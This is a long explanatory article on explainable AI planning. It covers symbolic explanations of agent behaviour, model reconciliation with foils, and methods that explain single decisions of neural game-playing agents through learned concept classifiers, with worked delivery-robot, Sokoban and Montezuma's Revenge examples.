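# Explaining AI behaviour in symbolic concepts, and how far those concepts match what neural networks represent

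## What does it mean to explain an agent's behaviour in symbols?

A symbolic explanation accounts for what an AI system did in terms of named facts and rules that people already use, such as that a robot took a key because the door ahead of it was locked. Many current systems choose their actions by computing over pixels or long lists of numbers that no person can read, without handling anything like "key" or "door", but people still ask about their behaviour in those terms. Researchers in automated planning and researchers who study the insides of neural networks have both tried to connect these computations to the concepts people use, and both start from a few ideas about how a system comes to act.

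### Agents, plans and policies

An agent is a system that chooses actions in sequence. Each action moves the world from one state to another. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, write this as a function that takes an action and a state and returns the new state and the cost of the action. A plan is a list of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, including states the agent may never reach.

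An agent's behaviour usually comes from planning or reinforcement learning. A planner uses a model of the task to work out where different sequences of actions would lead before choosing one. A reinforcement learner does not need such a model. It acts in the world or in a simulator, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy to increase them. The policy is often a neural network, which after training can turn a camera image directly into an action. Some systems combine the two methods. The chess program AlphaZero, for example, uses a trained network to guide its search.

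Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that highlighting the features that swayed a policy network towards a single action may not show how that action serves the agent's longer-term aim. Picking up a key, for example, makes sense only because the agent will reach a door later. The person asking for an explanation also usually has an alternative in mind, which the literature calls the foil, as in "why take the key rather than go straight to the door?" Chakraborti and colleagues treat even the question "why this plan?" as having a foil, which is every other plan.

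### A planning model for a delivery robot

A planning model is a symbolic description of a task. It lists the facts that can be true or false and the actions the agent can take. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the agent can carry it out), effects and a cost. Here is a model for a robot that starts at a loading dock, where a key hangs on a rack, and has to deliver a parcel to an office.

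| Action | Preconditions | Effects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| take-key | at-dock | has-key | 1 |
| go-to-door | at-dock | at-door, no longer at-dock | 5 |
| open-door | at-door, has-key | door-open | 1 |
| deliver | at-door, door-open | parcel-delivered | 2 |
| deliver-by-side-entrance | at-dock | parcel-delivered, no longer at-dock | 14 |

A state in this model is the set of facts true in it. The robot begins in the state {at-dock}, and the plan take-key, go-to-door, open-door, deliver reaches the goal at a cost of 9. An onlooker might propose skipping the key, which would seem to reduce the cost to 8, but that foil fails at its second step, open-door, because has-key is false. Using the side entrance works, but at a cost of 14. The model can therefore answer "why not do it my way?" either by identifying the step that fails and the fact missing there, or by showing that the alternative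 works but has a higher cost.

The standard notations for such models are STRIPS, which came out of a planner built at the Stanford Research Institute around 1970, and PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which McDermott and colleagues defined in 1998. In plain STRIPS, an action has the same cost in every state. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) let the cost depend on the state, because it often does in reinforcement learning tasks. They also argue that preconditions and effects fit folk psychology, the way people ordinarily make sense of what others do.

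Explanation is fairly easy when a planner runs on this model and the questioner shares it. A questioner with a different model needs it corrected, which planning researchers call model reconciliation. Explanation is harder when the robot has no such table inside it.

### What a network has instead

Suppose the robot's policy is a trained neural network. The camera image enters the network as numbers, each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and the last layer outputs an action. An activation is one of these numbers, computed for a given input. A representation is a pattern of activations that carries information about something, such as whether the gripper holds a key.

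It is tempting to look for the one activation that means has-key. There may be none. Take two activations, both of which depend on whether the robot holds the key and whether it carries a parcel:

| Robot holds | First activation | Second activation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| key | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| parcel | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| key and parcel | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the first activation is 1, the robot could have either the key or the parcel, and if the second is 0, it could have both or neither. Adding the two activations always resolves these ambiguities. Together the activations contain all the information, but each one alone mixes two concepts.

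The same is true of real networks, which have many more numbers. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) surveys methods for finding concepts in networks, including several for image networks, whose basic units are filters that respond to a visual pattern. Fong and others found that a weighted combination of filters captures a concept better than a single filter does. Mu and others found that they could describe a single filter more closely by using logical combinations of concepts, such as "water or river, but not blue".

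Anyone who uses the word "has-key" about such a network must first establish its grounding, the link between the symbol and the states or activations it applies to. A concept classifier, a detector trained for one concept, can supply that link. A linear probe is the simple version, which reads a weighted sum like the one in the table. There may be no combination that separates the two cases, because the network never needed to tell them apart.

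### The case for a symbolic interface

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, argue that machines need symbols to deal with people, but leave open whether they need them for their own reasoning. They think one possible response, building agents that reason in symbols from the start, conflates these two questions.

Kambhampati and colleagues arrive at a symbolic interface by ruling out two alternatives. People could learn to read the machine's internal representations, which they regard as a poor way to design our own future. Or people and machines could exchange only raw material that both can handle, such as images, videos and recorded movements. They believe this puts an intolerable load on people once a task has explicit rules. Telling the robot never to enter an office while the alarm is on takes one sentence, but teaching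 it the same rule through recordings takes many examples with and without the alarm, and the robot might still conclude that the rule was about the time of day. They therefore want the machine to give explanations and take advice in symbols, whatever it uses internally, while keeping pictures and demonstrations as additional channels.

Sreedharan and Kambhampati's *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable* illustrates the weakness of visual explanations with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a skull blocks the hero's way to a key. A player asks why the agent jumped over the skull instead of walking through it. The system could replay the walk and show the hero dying, or highlight the pixels that mattered. Neither would show a newcomer which feature of the scene was fatal, or that a sword would have changed the outcome. The rule "to move left you must not be next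 to the skull, or you must have the sword" explains both.

Sreedharan and colleagues found some experimental support for this. They had graduate students play a version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, with an unannounced rule that the player must first turn on a switch. Whenever a player attempted a move without meeting its precondition, the game restarted and showed an explanation. The 23 players who read the missing precondition in words finished in about 44 seconds on average. The 25 who saw a saliency map, an image with the supposedly important regions highlighted, took about 134 seconds, even though the highlighted region always included the switch. But the two groups received different information, since the sentence stated the rule and the map only marked a location. That words can state a rule is more or less the point of the argument, but the result is then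 limited to tasks whose rules fit into a sentence, which excludes teaching a tennis serve.

The symbols must also be ones people already understand. A learning system may well invent abstractions to save effort, and Kambhampati and colleagues see little reason to expect these to match human ones. Sreedharan and Kambhampati add a more technical reason: quite different planning models, built on different facts, can describe the same set of states and transitions. A program that invents its own facts could therefore produce a model that predicts the delivery task perfectly but doesn't explain it to people, because it uses facts like "fact 17", which is true whenever the robot has the key or stands at the dock.

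More recent work has taken up the same position. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* places possible interfaces (*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, 2026)

 on a spectrum that runs from a network's raw internal numbers, through causal graphs, to formal logic, and notes the price at the far end: people often have to write the symbols down by hand. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a move "from engine to interface", with the example of a pedestrian at a crossing who cannot inspect the internal representations of hundreds of automated vehicles. On this view the symbols need not mirror the machine's computation. But if an explanation does not have to mirror the computation, it has to be right about something else, and it matters a good deal what.

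### What an explanation can be accurate about

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), which concerns language models' accounts of people's decisions, requires any explanation to state its target first, because otherwise no evidence can count for or against it. Explanations of agents have three possible targets, which should be kept separate. An example of such an explanation is "The robot took the key because the door does not open without it."

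The sentence is accurate about the task if it is true of the environment. Anyone can check this by trying the door without the key.

The sentence is accurate about the agent's model if it states what that model implies about the task, even if the model is wrong. Suppose the building manager replaced the lock with a push-bar yesterday and nobody updated the planner. The sentence is now false about the task but still accurate about the agent's model. It is useful because it exposes the outdated precondition.

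An explanation is accurate about the computation if it names what caused the choice inside the system. The robot in the lock example might have a trained policy whose network learned to reach towards yellow lamps, because one hung over the key rack in every training run. The explanation that the robot takes the key because the door is locked would be true of the task, since the key opens the door, but the lock would play no part in the robot's choice. An engineer could find this out by an intervention, a deliberate change made to see whether behaviour follows. If the engineer switched off the lamp and left the lock alone, the robot would go to the door without the key.

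The same gap can occur with planners. A planner's explanation for avoiding the side entrance could correctly state that using it has a cost of 14, while the chosen plan has a cost of 9, even if the planner reused a plan stored the day before and never compared the two figures. A trained policy may have no separate model of the task for an explanation to describe accurately. Sreedharan and colleagues get round this by defining the agent's model broadly, as anything from which one can sample experiences, including a simulator. This makes their method widely usable, but when a simulator serves as the model, accuracy about "the agent's model" means accuracy about the simulated task.

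Surveys make similar distinctions, with slightly different boundaries. Chakraborti and colleagues separate explanations of the algorithm from explanations of the model, which hold regardless of how the agent arrived at its plan. Baier and colleagues list three objects of explanation: the sequence of decisions and what influenced it, the working of the algorithm, and the environment as the agent's world model captures it. They include mismatches between the world model and reality in the third, which puts the task and the agent's model in one category, though the push-bar door example gives a reason to separate them.

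Putting an explanation in plain language does not by itself make it match the computation more closely. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) make this argument about the text that language models produce before an answer, which readers easily take for a record of how the model reached that answer.

### Preference and process accounts

Pat Langley drew a related distinction in "Varieties of Explainable Agency", a paper for the explainable-planning workshop at the ICAPS conference in 2019. As Sreedharan and Kambhampati report it, a preference account explains why the decision is better than the alternative the user raised, and a process account explains why and how the system came to make it. "The side entrance costs 14 and this route costs 9" is a preference account, which is checked against the task or the agent's model. "The lamp set off the reaching movement" is a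 process account, which is checked against the computation.

Sreedharan and Kambhampati hold that symbolic models built after the fact suit preference accounts especially well, because one can compare two plans in such a model without knowing how the agent found either. The Sokoban players got this kind of help, learning the rules of the game but nothing about the inside of any network. Sreedharan and Kambhampati also warn against presenting such an explanation as a process account. An agent with a good internal model may still fail to use it correctly when it decides, and a user who hears a tidy reason will credit the agent with reasoning it did not do. They suggest some first checks, such as changing the concept named in the explanation and seeing whether the agent's choice changes.

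Langley sets the bar higher. In Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*,

 the question is whether plausible after-the-fact rationalisations should count as explanations when the decision procedure itself is unreadable, and the answer is no. Only genuine insight into why the agent acted will do, so agents should decide in ways that are transparent to begin with, and opaque policies learned from large training sets "will not suffice". Kambhampati and colleagues would let the agent compute however it likes and ask only for an interface.

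Much of this disagreement depends on what the listener wants to do with the explanation. To decide whether to accept the robot's route today, a listener needs to know that the door is locked and the side entrance is slow, and a preference account includes both facts. But someone considering installing the robot in a second building needs to know about the lamp. With the same lock and the same costs, the preference account would be just as true there, but the robot would arrive at the door without a key.

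## How does a planning model explain a plan to someone who expected another?

Someone who shares a robot's planning model, and can search it equally well, can see that its plan is the best available. But people usually have a different model in mind. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) criticise earlier planners for justifying plans only in terms of the planner's own model, and call such justifications soliloquies. Such a justification suits an engineer who knows the model well. Anyone else might follow every step and still think the robot chose badly, because there is a better plan in their own model.

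In their alternative, model reconciliation, an explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model. After the corrections, the robot's plan should be optimal in that model too, meaning that no other plan in it is better.

### Reconciling two models of one building

In another version of the delivery robot example, the robot can reach the office along a corridor at a cost of 7 or through a locked door at a cost of 3. Fetching the key adds 6, which brings the door route to 9, so the robot takes the corridor. The person watching thinks the door is unlocked, so they expected a trip costing 3 and see one costing 7. They also think recharging costs 2 when it costs 4, though neither route involves recharging.

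The method starts from the robot's plan, the robot's model, and the robot's estimate of the person's model. It first breaks each model into short statements, such as "opening the door has the precondition has-key" or "recharging has cost 4". Comparing the two sets gives the differences, which here are the missing precondition and the wrong recharging cost. (Formally, correcting a cost takes two edits, one to delete the old figure and one to add the new one. The example counts them as one.)

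The search then starts from the person's model and makes one correction at a time. Each correction produces a model between the person's and the robot's. The program finds the lowest-cost plan in that model and compares its cost with that of the robot's plan. If the costs are equal, the robot's plan is optimal in that model and the search stops. Because the search tries smaller sets of corrections before larger ones, the first set that makes the robot's plan optimal is also one of the smallest that can.

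| Corrections to the person's model | Corridor route | Door route | Is the corridor optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | 3 | no |
| recharging cost | 7 | 3 | no |
| key precondition | 7 | 9 | yes |
| both | 7 | 9 | yes |

The key precondition alone passes the test, so the search never builds the model in the last row. The robot therefore tells the person only that the door needs a key. The person already knows the cost of fetching the key and can work out the 9.

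A false explanation such as "The door is on fire" would also have made the corridor optimal in the person's model. Chakraborti and colleagues rule this out by requiring every correction to agree with the robot's own model, and they point out that without this rule the same search could produce convincing lies. The robot can still leave things out. The person still has the wrong recharging cost and may be puzzled again when the battery runs low.

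### Complete and minimal explanations

An explanation is complete if the robot's plan costs no more than any other plan in the corrected model. A minimally complete explanation is a complete one with the fewest corrections. Reporting every difference between the models also gives a complete explanation, but in the example it would include the recharging cost. Reporting only the differences that concern actions in the robot's plan would produce nothing here, because the missing precondition belongs to the door, which the plan avoids.

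Later information can undo a minimally complete explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues show this with the Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple. Its tuck action does both. If someone who knows none of this asks why the robot tucks its arm, "moving requires a tucked arm" is a sufficient answer. But if they later learn that moving also requires a lowered torso, and still don't know that tucking lowers it, they will expect a separate crouching action and the robot's plan will look faulty again. A monotonic explanation is one that no further true information about the robot's model can undo. The shortest one here is that tucking also lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso.

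There can also be several equally short explanations. Suppose the locked door is also slow, which adds another 5 to that route, and the person knows about neither problem. Mentioning the key brings the door route to 9 in their model, and mentioning the delay brings it to 8. Either would make the corridor optimal, so the method could give either.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search on standard planning problems, creating the person's model by deleting random preconditions and effects. With ten deletions, the minimally complete explanations in two of the three domains needed only one to three corrections. In the third, a logistics domain with five deletions, they needed four or five of the five possible corrections. The search took 18 seconds on one block-stacking problem when the models had three differences and nearly two hours when they had ten, because each extra difference doubles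 the number of intermediate models. A faster version replaces the optimality test with simpler checks, such as whether the plan works and whether each action serves some purpose. On two logistics problems, it returned only three corrections, although a complete explanation needs five.

The person can shorten the explanation by naming a foil, the alternative plan they expected. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, describe a version in which the robot's plan only has to be at least as good as the alternatives the person raises, rather than every possible plan. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studies a related kind of agent, programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and reports that the median length of explanations with a foil stayed flat as the full explanations grew. People trusted the system more when they received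 explanations with a foil, though whether they preferred them depended on the scenario. The foil has to be the one the person has in mind, and the safest way to identify it is to ask them.

### Trying it on people

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in a follow-up also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, ran two studies set in a building after a disaster. A robot inside has an up-to-date map, while its human commander outside has the old map, which doesn't show the rubble or the newly opened paths.

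In the first study, participants played the robot. For each of 12 routes, they saw both maps and marked the changes to the commander's map that they thought would show the route was correct and optimal. The 12 participants who received only this instruction mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another 10 were also asked to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. Participants were more confident that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some also compared the route with particular alternatives or broke down the costs.

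In the second study, 27 people took the commander's role and judged whether the robot's route on each of 12 maps was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The explanations were minimal, listed every difference, or covered only the actions in the plan. The researchers report that people who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly judged the route correctly.

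Participants in that experiment could have scored well after a minimal or full explanation by simply trusting the robot, because the right answer was always "optimal". The results for explanations restricted to actions in the plan are more informative, because on some maps these explanations showed only that the route would work, and participants still tended to answer correctly. The experiment had no group without access to explanations. The experimenters had also drawn the commander's map themselves, so the robot knew the person's model exactly.

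The study also tested having the robot do what the person expects, so that no explanation would be needed. Routes that were already optimal on the person's map had a plan cost of 16, while the robot's own best routes had an average plan cost of 5.5 but needed 2.5 corrections to explain. Participants still asked for an explanation of the expected routes about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues put this down partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to people not being optimal planners, so they may not recognise the best route even on their own map.

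### Turning the question into a constraint

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that turns the person's question into a constraint, adds it to the planner's model, and plans again. "Why not go through the door?" becomes the constraint that the plan must include opening the door. The planner returns a plan that fetches the key and opens the door, and the person can compare its cost of 9 with the corridor plan's 7. The person sees the key in the new plan and learns which precondition they had missed, without the robot needing an estimate of the person's model.

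The person can then add another constraint, drop the first one, or return to an earlier version. A constraint only removes plans from consideration, so an optimal planner can never find a better plan after one is added. But many practical planners return a plan that works without ensuring it is the best one, so the person's suggestion sometimes improves it. Krarup and colleagues therefore describe the exchange as a negotiation, which may well end with the person keeping their own plan.

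To find out which constraints people would need, researchers had 15 participants ask questions about plans shown in three videos. Of the 168 questions, 157 began with "why". Participants most often asked why an action was in the plan at all (75 questions). They also asked why the robot did one thing rather than another, or why it did something at a particular time. The system can translate about 90 per cent of the questions into constraints.

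When the person's suggestion is added as a constraint, the planner returns an example. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati note that one costlier plan containing the suggested action doesn't explain why every plan containing it is worse. Constraints are also less helpful when the person wants something impossible. If they ask to use the door without fetching the key, the planner finds no plan, and that failure alone doesn't show them which precondition is missing.

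### When nobody can compute the optimal plan

Model reconciliation requires checking that a plan is optimal. This may be impossible in a hybrid system, which combines discrete actions with continuously changing quantities, such as a robot's battery charge as it drives. In *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Sarwar (2025) notes that optimal planning for hybrid systems is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every such problem. Sarwar also questions whether an explanation needs an optimal plan.

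The thesis uses the same approach of changing the model and planning again. The planner only has to find some plan that fits the question. To make the comparison fairer, an accompanying tool repeats the process under different limits and searches for the best alternative the planner can produce.

But if the planner finds no such plan, the person can't tell whether none exists or the planner failed to find one. Sarwar addresses this with bounded reachability analysis, which examines every state the system could reach within a set bound. If the goal is not among them, no plan exists within that bound, though one may exist beyond it.

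Sarwar also adapts model reconciliation to problems where the person expects a plan but none exists, so the explanation doesn't have to show that a plan is optimal. The method searches the possible paths to the goal for a set of conditions that can't all hold together, though the rest could if any one were dropped. For the delivery robot, these might be that the battery lasts ten minutes, the only open route takes twelve, and there is no charger on the way. The robot can then correct whichever of these the person has wrong.

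### Guessing what the person believes

The 2017 paper assumes that the robot has the person's model, in the same format as its own, but says that in practice the robot would have to learn that model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the assumption unrealistic for robots that assist people, since people don't want to spell out everything they believe about a task.

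Overestimating what the person knows does more harm than underestimating it. A robot that wrongly thinks the person doesn't know about the key tells them something they already knew. But if it wrongly thinks they do know, its search starts from a model in which taking the corridor is already optimal, so it stops at once and explains nothing.

Sreedharan and colleagues handle uncertainty about the person's model by marking some of its preconditions and effects as possible. Ten such entries give 1,024 possible models, and the robot can look for an explanation that works for all of them. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) instead represents the person's beliefs with a probability distribution. The assistive robotics paper uses a language model to identify the likely differences, so the robot never has to write out the person's model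 in full.

*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026), which concerns passing a half-finished task to someone else, rejects modelling the recipient at all, because a system that did so "would rest on an unverifiable estimate". Its method instead reconciles reports about the state of the task and records where each piece of information came from. This makes sense for a handover, where the recipient mainly needs to know the state of the task. It is less useful to someone who wants to know why the robot ignored the door, because the answer depends on what they believed about the door. Asking them, as Krarup and colleagues do, seems better than either guessing what they believed or ignoring it.

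Reconciliation also assumes that the robot's model is correct. If the person knows that a push-bar has replaced the lock but the robot's model still has the lock, the method will replace the person's true belief with a false one. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) drops this assumption and lets a conversation change either model, which is clearly better in the push-bar case.

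### Working out what follows

Telling someone that the door needs a key helps only if they then compare 9 with 7. This is easy with two routes but not with thirty actions and five corrections, yet the definition of a complete explanation treats the listener as a perfect planner. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati suggest letting people ask about particular alternatives, simplifying the problem, or showing example plans. They also admit that nobody can yet model human reasoning well enough to predict how much effort a given explanation will take.

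Another remedy is to split the explanation into parts and give each one shortly before the action it explains, as Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) do in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*. They tested this with a simulated Mars rover. The instructions to participants did not mention that the rover's storage is limited or that its camera needs calibrating. Participants solved spatial puzzles while watching 30 actions, two of which the researchers had inserted at random, and said which actions seemed questionable.

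Of 150 recruits, 94 gave usable answers. Their accuracy was about 0.80 when the whole minimal explanation came at the start and 0.85 to 0.87 for three staged versions, which they also reported as a lower workload. Splitting the explanation at random gave only 0.75, so the benefit came from the timing rather than from smaller portions. The analysis kept only people who had spotted both inserted actions, so accuracy improved because people wrongly questioned fewer of the sound actions. The study provides little evidence on whether staged explanations help people catch a robot's mistakes.

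The order of an explanation may matter too. In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020) argue that people revise their idea of the plan after each new piece of information, so a good order keeps them from changing their minds back and forth. They learned an order from how people explained things to each other, then tested it on participants who had to find a safe way out of a damaged plant. With the learned order, 26 of 27 participants found the correct plan, compared with 41 of 48 with a random order. That difference could easily be chance in groups this small. The learned order also reduced reported workload by a statistically significant amount, which is better evidence for the idea.

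All of these methods need a shared vocabulary. Krarup and colleagues state that the person and the planner must use the same names for actions, facts and objects. A conversational interface, like the one in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), lets people phrase questions in their own words, but the planner still needs a symbol for whatever they ask about.

### When the symbols are part of the computation

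Reconciliation gives explanations that are accurate about the robot's model, because every correction comes from that model. They can also be accurate about the computation, if the planner searched this model and chose by cost. An engineer can check this by changing the model and running the planner again. Without the key precondition, the door route costs 3 and an optimal planner has to take it. With a different recharging cost, the robot still takes the corridor. The precondition therefore affected the choice, and it appears in the explanation in the same symbols the planner used.

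This depends on the planner. A planner that returns the first workable plan may have chosen the corridor because it tried that route first, without comparing costs. It would choose the corridor again after the deletion.

Even with an optimal planner, a minimal explanation gives the listener information they were missing, which may not be what determined the choice. In the case of the slow, locked door, deleting the key precondition alone leaves the door route at 8, and the robot still takes the corridor. The door's slowness and the need for a key were each sufficient reason to avoid it, but the person heard only one of them. An engineer who wants to know what would change the robot's behaviour should therefore edit the robot's model and replan, instead of relying on an explanation designed to correct the listener's model.

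## How can symbols explain one decision of an agent that does not reason in them?

An engineer can delete the key precondition and replan only because the robot's planner has a list of preconditions. An agent that works from pixels, or from the raw memory of a game console, has no such list. In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022, Sreedharan and colleagues nevertheless explain single decisions of such agents in symbols. The user proposes one foil, and a program looks for a fact in the user's vocabulary that shows what is wrong with it. The researchers don't try to translate the agent's whole model of the task.

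### What the program needs

The agent must have a model of the task that the program can run. Given a state and an action, the model returns either the next state and the action's cost or a failure, which can mean that the action is impossible or breaks a safety rule. The program only needs to test actions in the model, not read how it works, so a simulator is enough.

The user supplies the concepts, which are yes-or-no facts about a state, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left". Each concept has its own classifier, trained on examples of states where the concept holds and states where it doesn't. The classifier can take as input either the state itself or the activations of the agent's network. Running all the classifiers on a state produces a list of the concepts that hold there, much like a state in a planning model.

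In the Montezuma's Revenge example, the agent plans to jump over the skull and go on to the key, at a total cost of 20. One user asks why the hero doesn't walk left through the skull. Another asks why he doesn't attack it (Sreedharan and colleagues added an attack action to the game for this example). The program runs both of these alternatives, called foils, in the agent's model and finds that walking left fails, while attacking works but has a much higher total cost. If a foil were as good as the plan, the agent could adopt it. The program finishes this comparison before it starts searching, so the search only has to find a way to put the reason into words.

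### A symbolic model of one corner of the task

Refuting one foil takes only a few pieces of a planning model, and those pieces need to hold only near the plan and the foil. Sreedharan and colleagues define a local symbolic approximation accordingly. Write C(s) for the set of concepts true in state s, and T(s, a) for the state that action a leads to. A symbolic model is a local approximation of the agent's model, for a chosen set of states, if it meets these conditions:

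- For every state in the set and every action, applying the symbolic action to the concepts true now gives the concepts true next, so that a(C(s)) = C(T(s, a)). An action that fails in the agent's model also fails in the symbolic one.
- Each action costs the same in both models.
- The symbolic goal consists of the concepts that all goal states in the set share.

If the set includes every state that the plan and the foil pass through, both models agree on which of the two is better.

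When there are finitely many states and actions, such an approximation always exists, but the proof defines a separate concept for every state, so the model is correct but its explanations are useless ("moving left fails in state 4,071"). With concepts that people use, there may be no exact approximation. Complicated rules are less of a problem, because the program can treat "no skull on the left, or holding a sword" as one compound concept and compute its value from the simple classifiers.

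The program stays local by sampling states on short random walks from states on the plan or the foil. The rules it finds depend on where it samples. Sreedharan and Kambhampati point out that the hero can't get a sword on the first screen, so a search confined to that screen will produce the rule "no skull on the left", without the exception for swords. This shorter rule is true on that screen, but a player who applied it on a later screen while holding a sword would be wrong. A local explanation should therefore include where it holds.

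### Finding the missing precondition

To find a missing precondition, the program starts from the state where the foil failed. Any concept that is false there is a candidate, since its absence could be why the action failed. The program then samples other states and tries the same action in each. If the action succeeds while a candidate is false, the program drops that candidate, because the action evidently doesn't need it.

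Here is an elimination for moving left into the skull, with three candidates and two sampled states in which the move succeeded:

| State | No skull on the left | On the top platform | Holding the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom floor, facing the skull (move fails) | false | false | false |
| Top platform (move succeeds) | true | true | false |
| Bottom floor, skull behind the hero (move succeeds) | true | false | false |

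The hero moved left on the top platform without the key, which rules out "holding the key". It also moved left on the bottom floor, which rules out "on the top platform". Only "no skull on the left" remains, so the user learns that the foil failed because the hero can't move left when a skull is there.

Sampled failures do not eliminate any candidates. If the hero also fails to move left while on a ladder, the ladder may be the cause, whether or not the skull also prevents the move. If a further success eliminated the last candidate, the program would report that the vocabulary lacks a concept instead of giving a wrong reason.

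The program names only one missing precondition, even when there are several. Sreedharan and colleagues chose this because social science research suggests that people prefer selective explanations. A player who deals with the skull may therefore find that the move still fails because another precondition is missing.

### How much a surviving candidate proves

A candidate can remain because the action needs it or because it is true in nearly every state. Suppose the hero was on his last life when he walked into the skull. "Has a spare life" is then also a candidate, and it will take a long time to eliminate if the hero has a spare life in almost all the sampled states.

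Sreedharan and colleagues therefore attach a probability to each candidate. Let p be the share of sampled states in which a concept is true. If the action requires the concept, the concept is true every time the action succeeds. If not, they assume that it turns up in those states as often as anywhere else, with probability p. Suppose also that the classifiers are perfect, the samples are independent, and the concept starts with a probability of 0.5 of being a precondition. After n successes, all with the concept present, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is one:

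0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × pⁿ) = 1 / (1 + pⁿ)

| Share of states where the concept is true (p) | After 1 success | After 5 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.97 | over 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.63 | over 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

Five successes raise the probability that a concept is a precondition to 0.97 if the concept is true half the time. For a concept true in 99 per cent of states, the probability is only 0.73 after a hundred successes, because the concept would have been true in nearly all of them even if the action did not require it. Many useful preconditions are true about this often. Skulls, ropes and ledges take up little of the game, so "no skull on the left" is true almost everywhere.

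The failure determines which concepts become candidates, but the calculation of their probabilities uses only successes. This seems wasteful. If moving left rarely fails, and it fails in one of the few places with a skull on the left, that would be quite a coincidence unless the skull mattered. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) gives an example of how much negative evidence can matter. It describes a system that learns planning models from images and treats certain actions that never occurred in a state as evidence that they are impossible there. Without this evidence, the learned model could distinguish only two states in each of the two test domains, and planning success fell to 0 per cent.

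Other simplifications make the confidence too high. Successive states on a random walk resemble each other, so a hundred steps along an empty platform provide less evidence than a hundred independent samples. In one Sokoban variant, Sreedharan and colleagues checked their assumption that irrelevant concepts are equally common whether or not an action succeeds. It held well, with no frequency off by more than 0.018. But they also found that many of the concepts people had suggested overlapped or meant the same thing, while the experiments treated all concepts as independent. If two concepts are true in exactly the same states, sampling cannot show which one the action requires.

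Classifier errors can also eliminate a true precondition. Under strict elimination, one false negative is enough. Even if a classifier is right 99.7 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a true precondition has only about a three in four chance of getting through a hundred successes without one. Sreedharan and colleagues found that misreadings eliminated the correct precondition and left no candidates. In the version they used for their results, a negative reading only lowers a candidate's probability, by an amount that depends on how often that classifier errs, and the program drops the candidate when its probability falls below 0.01. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) handles noisy classifiers more crudely, by discarding any learned action rule that rests on too small a share of the recorded examples. This removes rules based on freak readings, but presumably also some based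 on rare but genuine cases.

### When the foil works but costs too much

No step of the attack foil fails, so the program looks for facts that make its actions high-cost. It uses an abstract cost function, which gives an action's lowest cost across all states where a given set of concepts is true. In the example, attacking when a skull is on the left costs at least 500. The agent's whole plan costs 20, so this fact is enough to explain the choice to the user.

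When the extra cost builds up over several steps, the program picks, for each step of the foil, the true concept that guarantees the highest minimum cost for the action. If these minimums add up to more than the cost of the plan, the program has an explanation. Otherwise it tries again with up to two concepts per step, then three. This tends to keep the explanation short but doesn't guarantee that it is the shortest.

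In one of the Sokoban variants, pushing the box costs 10 while the switch is off and 1 while it is on, and every other action costs 1. Suppose the plan takes a detour to the switch and costs 12, while the foil goes straight to the box, with four moves and three pushes. There may be a wall on the left during all three pushes, but pushing beside a wall sometimes costs only 1, so "wall on the left" guarantees only that the foil costs at least 7. "Switch off" guarantees that it costs at least 4 + 30 = 34, which is more than 12 and therefore explains why the detour is worthwhile.

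The program estimates these minimums from samples, which can miss the lowest-cost case. If the classifiers are right, the estimate can be too high but never too low, so a small sample can make the foil look worse than it is. The confidence calculation allows for this much as before, except that p is now how often the action costs that much in general.

All the experiments used deterministic games. For tasks that involve chance, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest simulating the foil many times and explaining its worst, best or most likely outcome. If a concept depends on what happened earlier, a classifier could take the history as input instead of the current state.

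### Results in two games

For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers produced four failing foils by playing the game, three on the first screen and one on the fourth. The agent's states were the contents of the console's memory. The researchers wrote ten concepts for each screen and used scripts to find examples, typically about 600 where a concept was true and 1,200 where it was false. The classifiers averaged 99.72 per cent accuracy. Adding the negation of every concept gave the program 20 to choose from on each screen.

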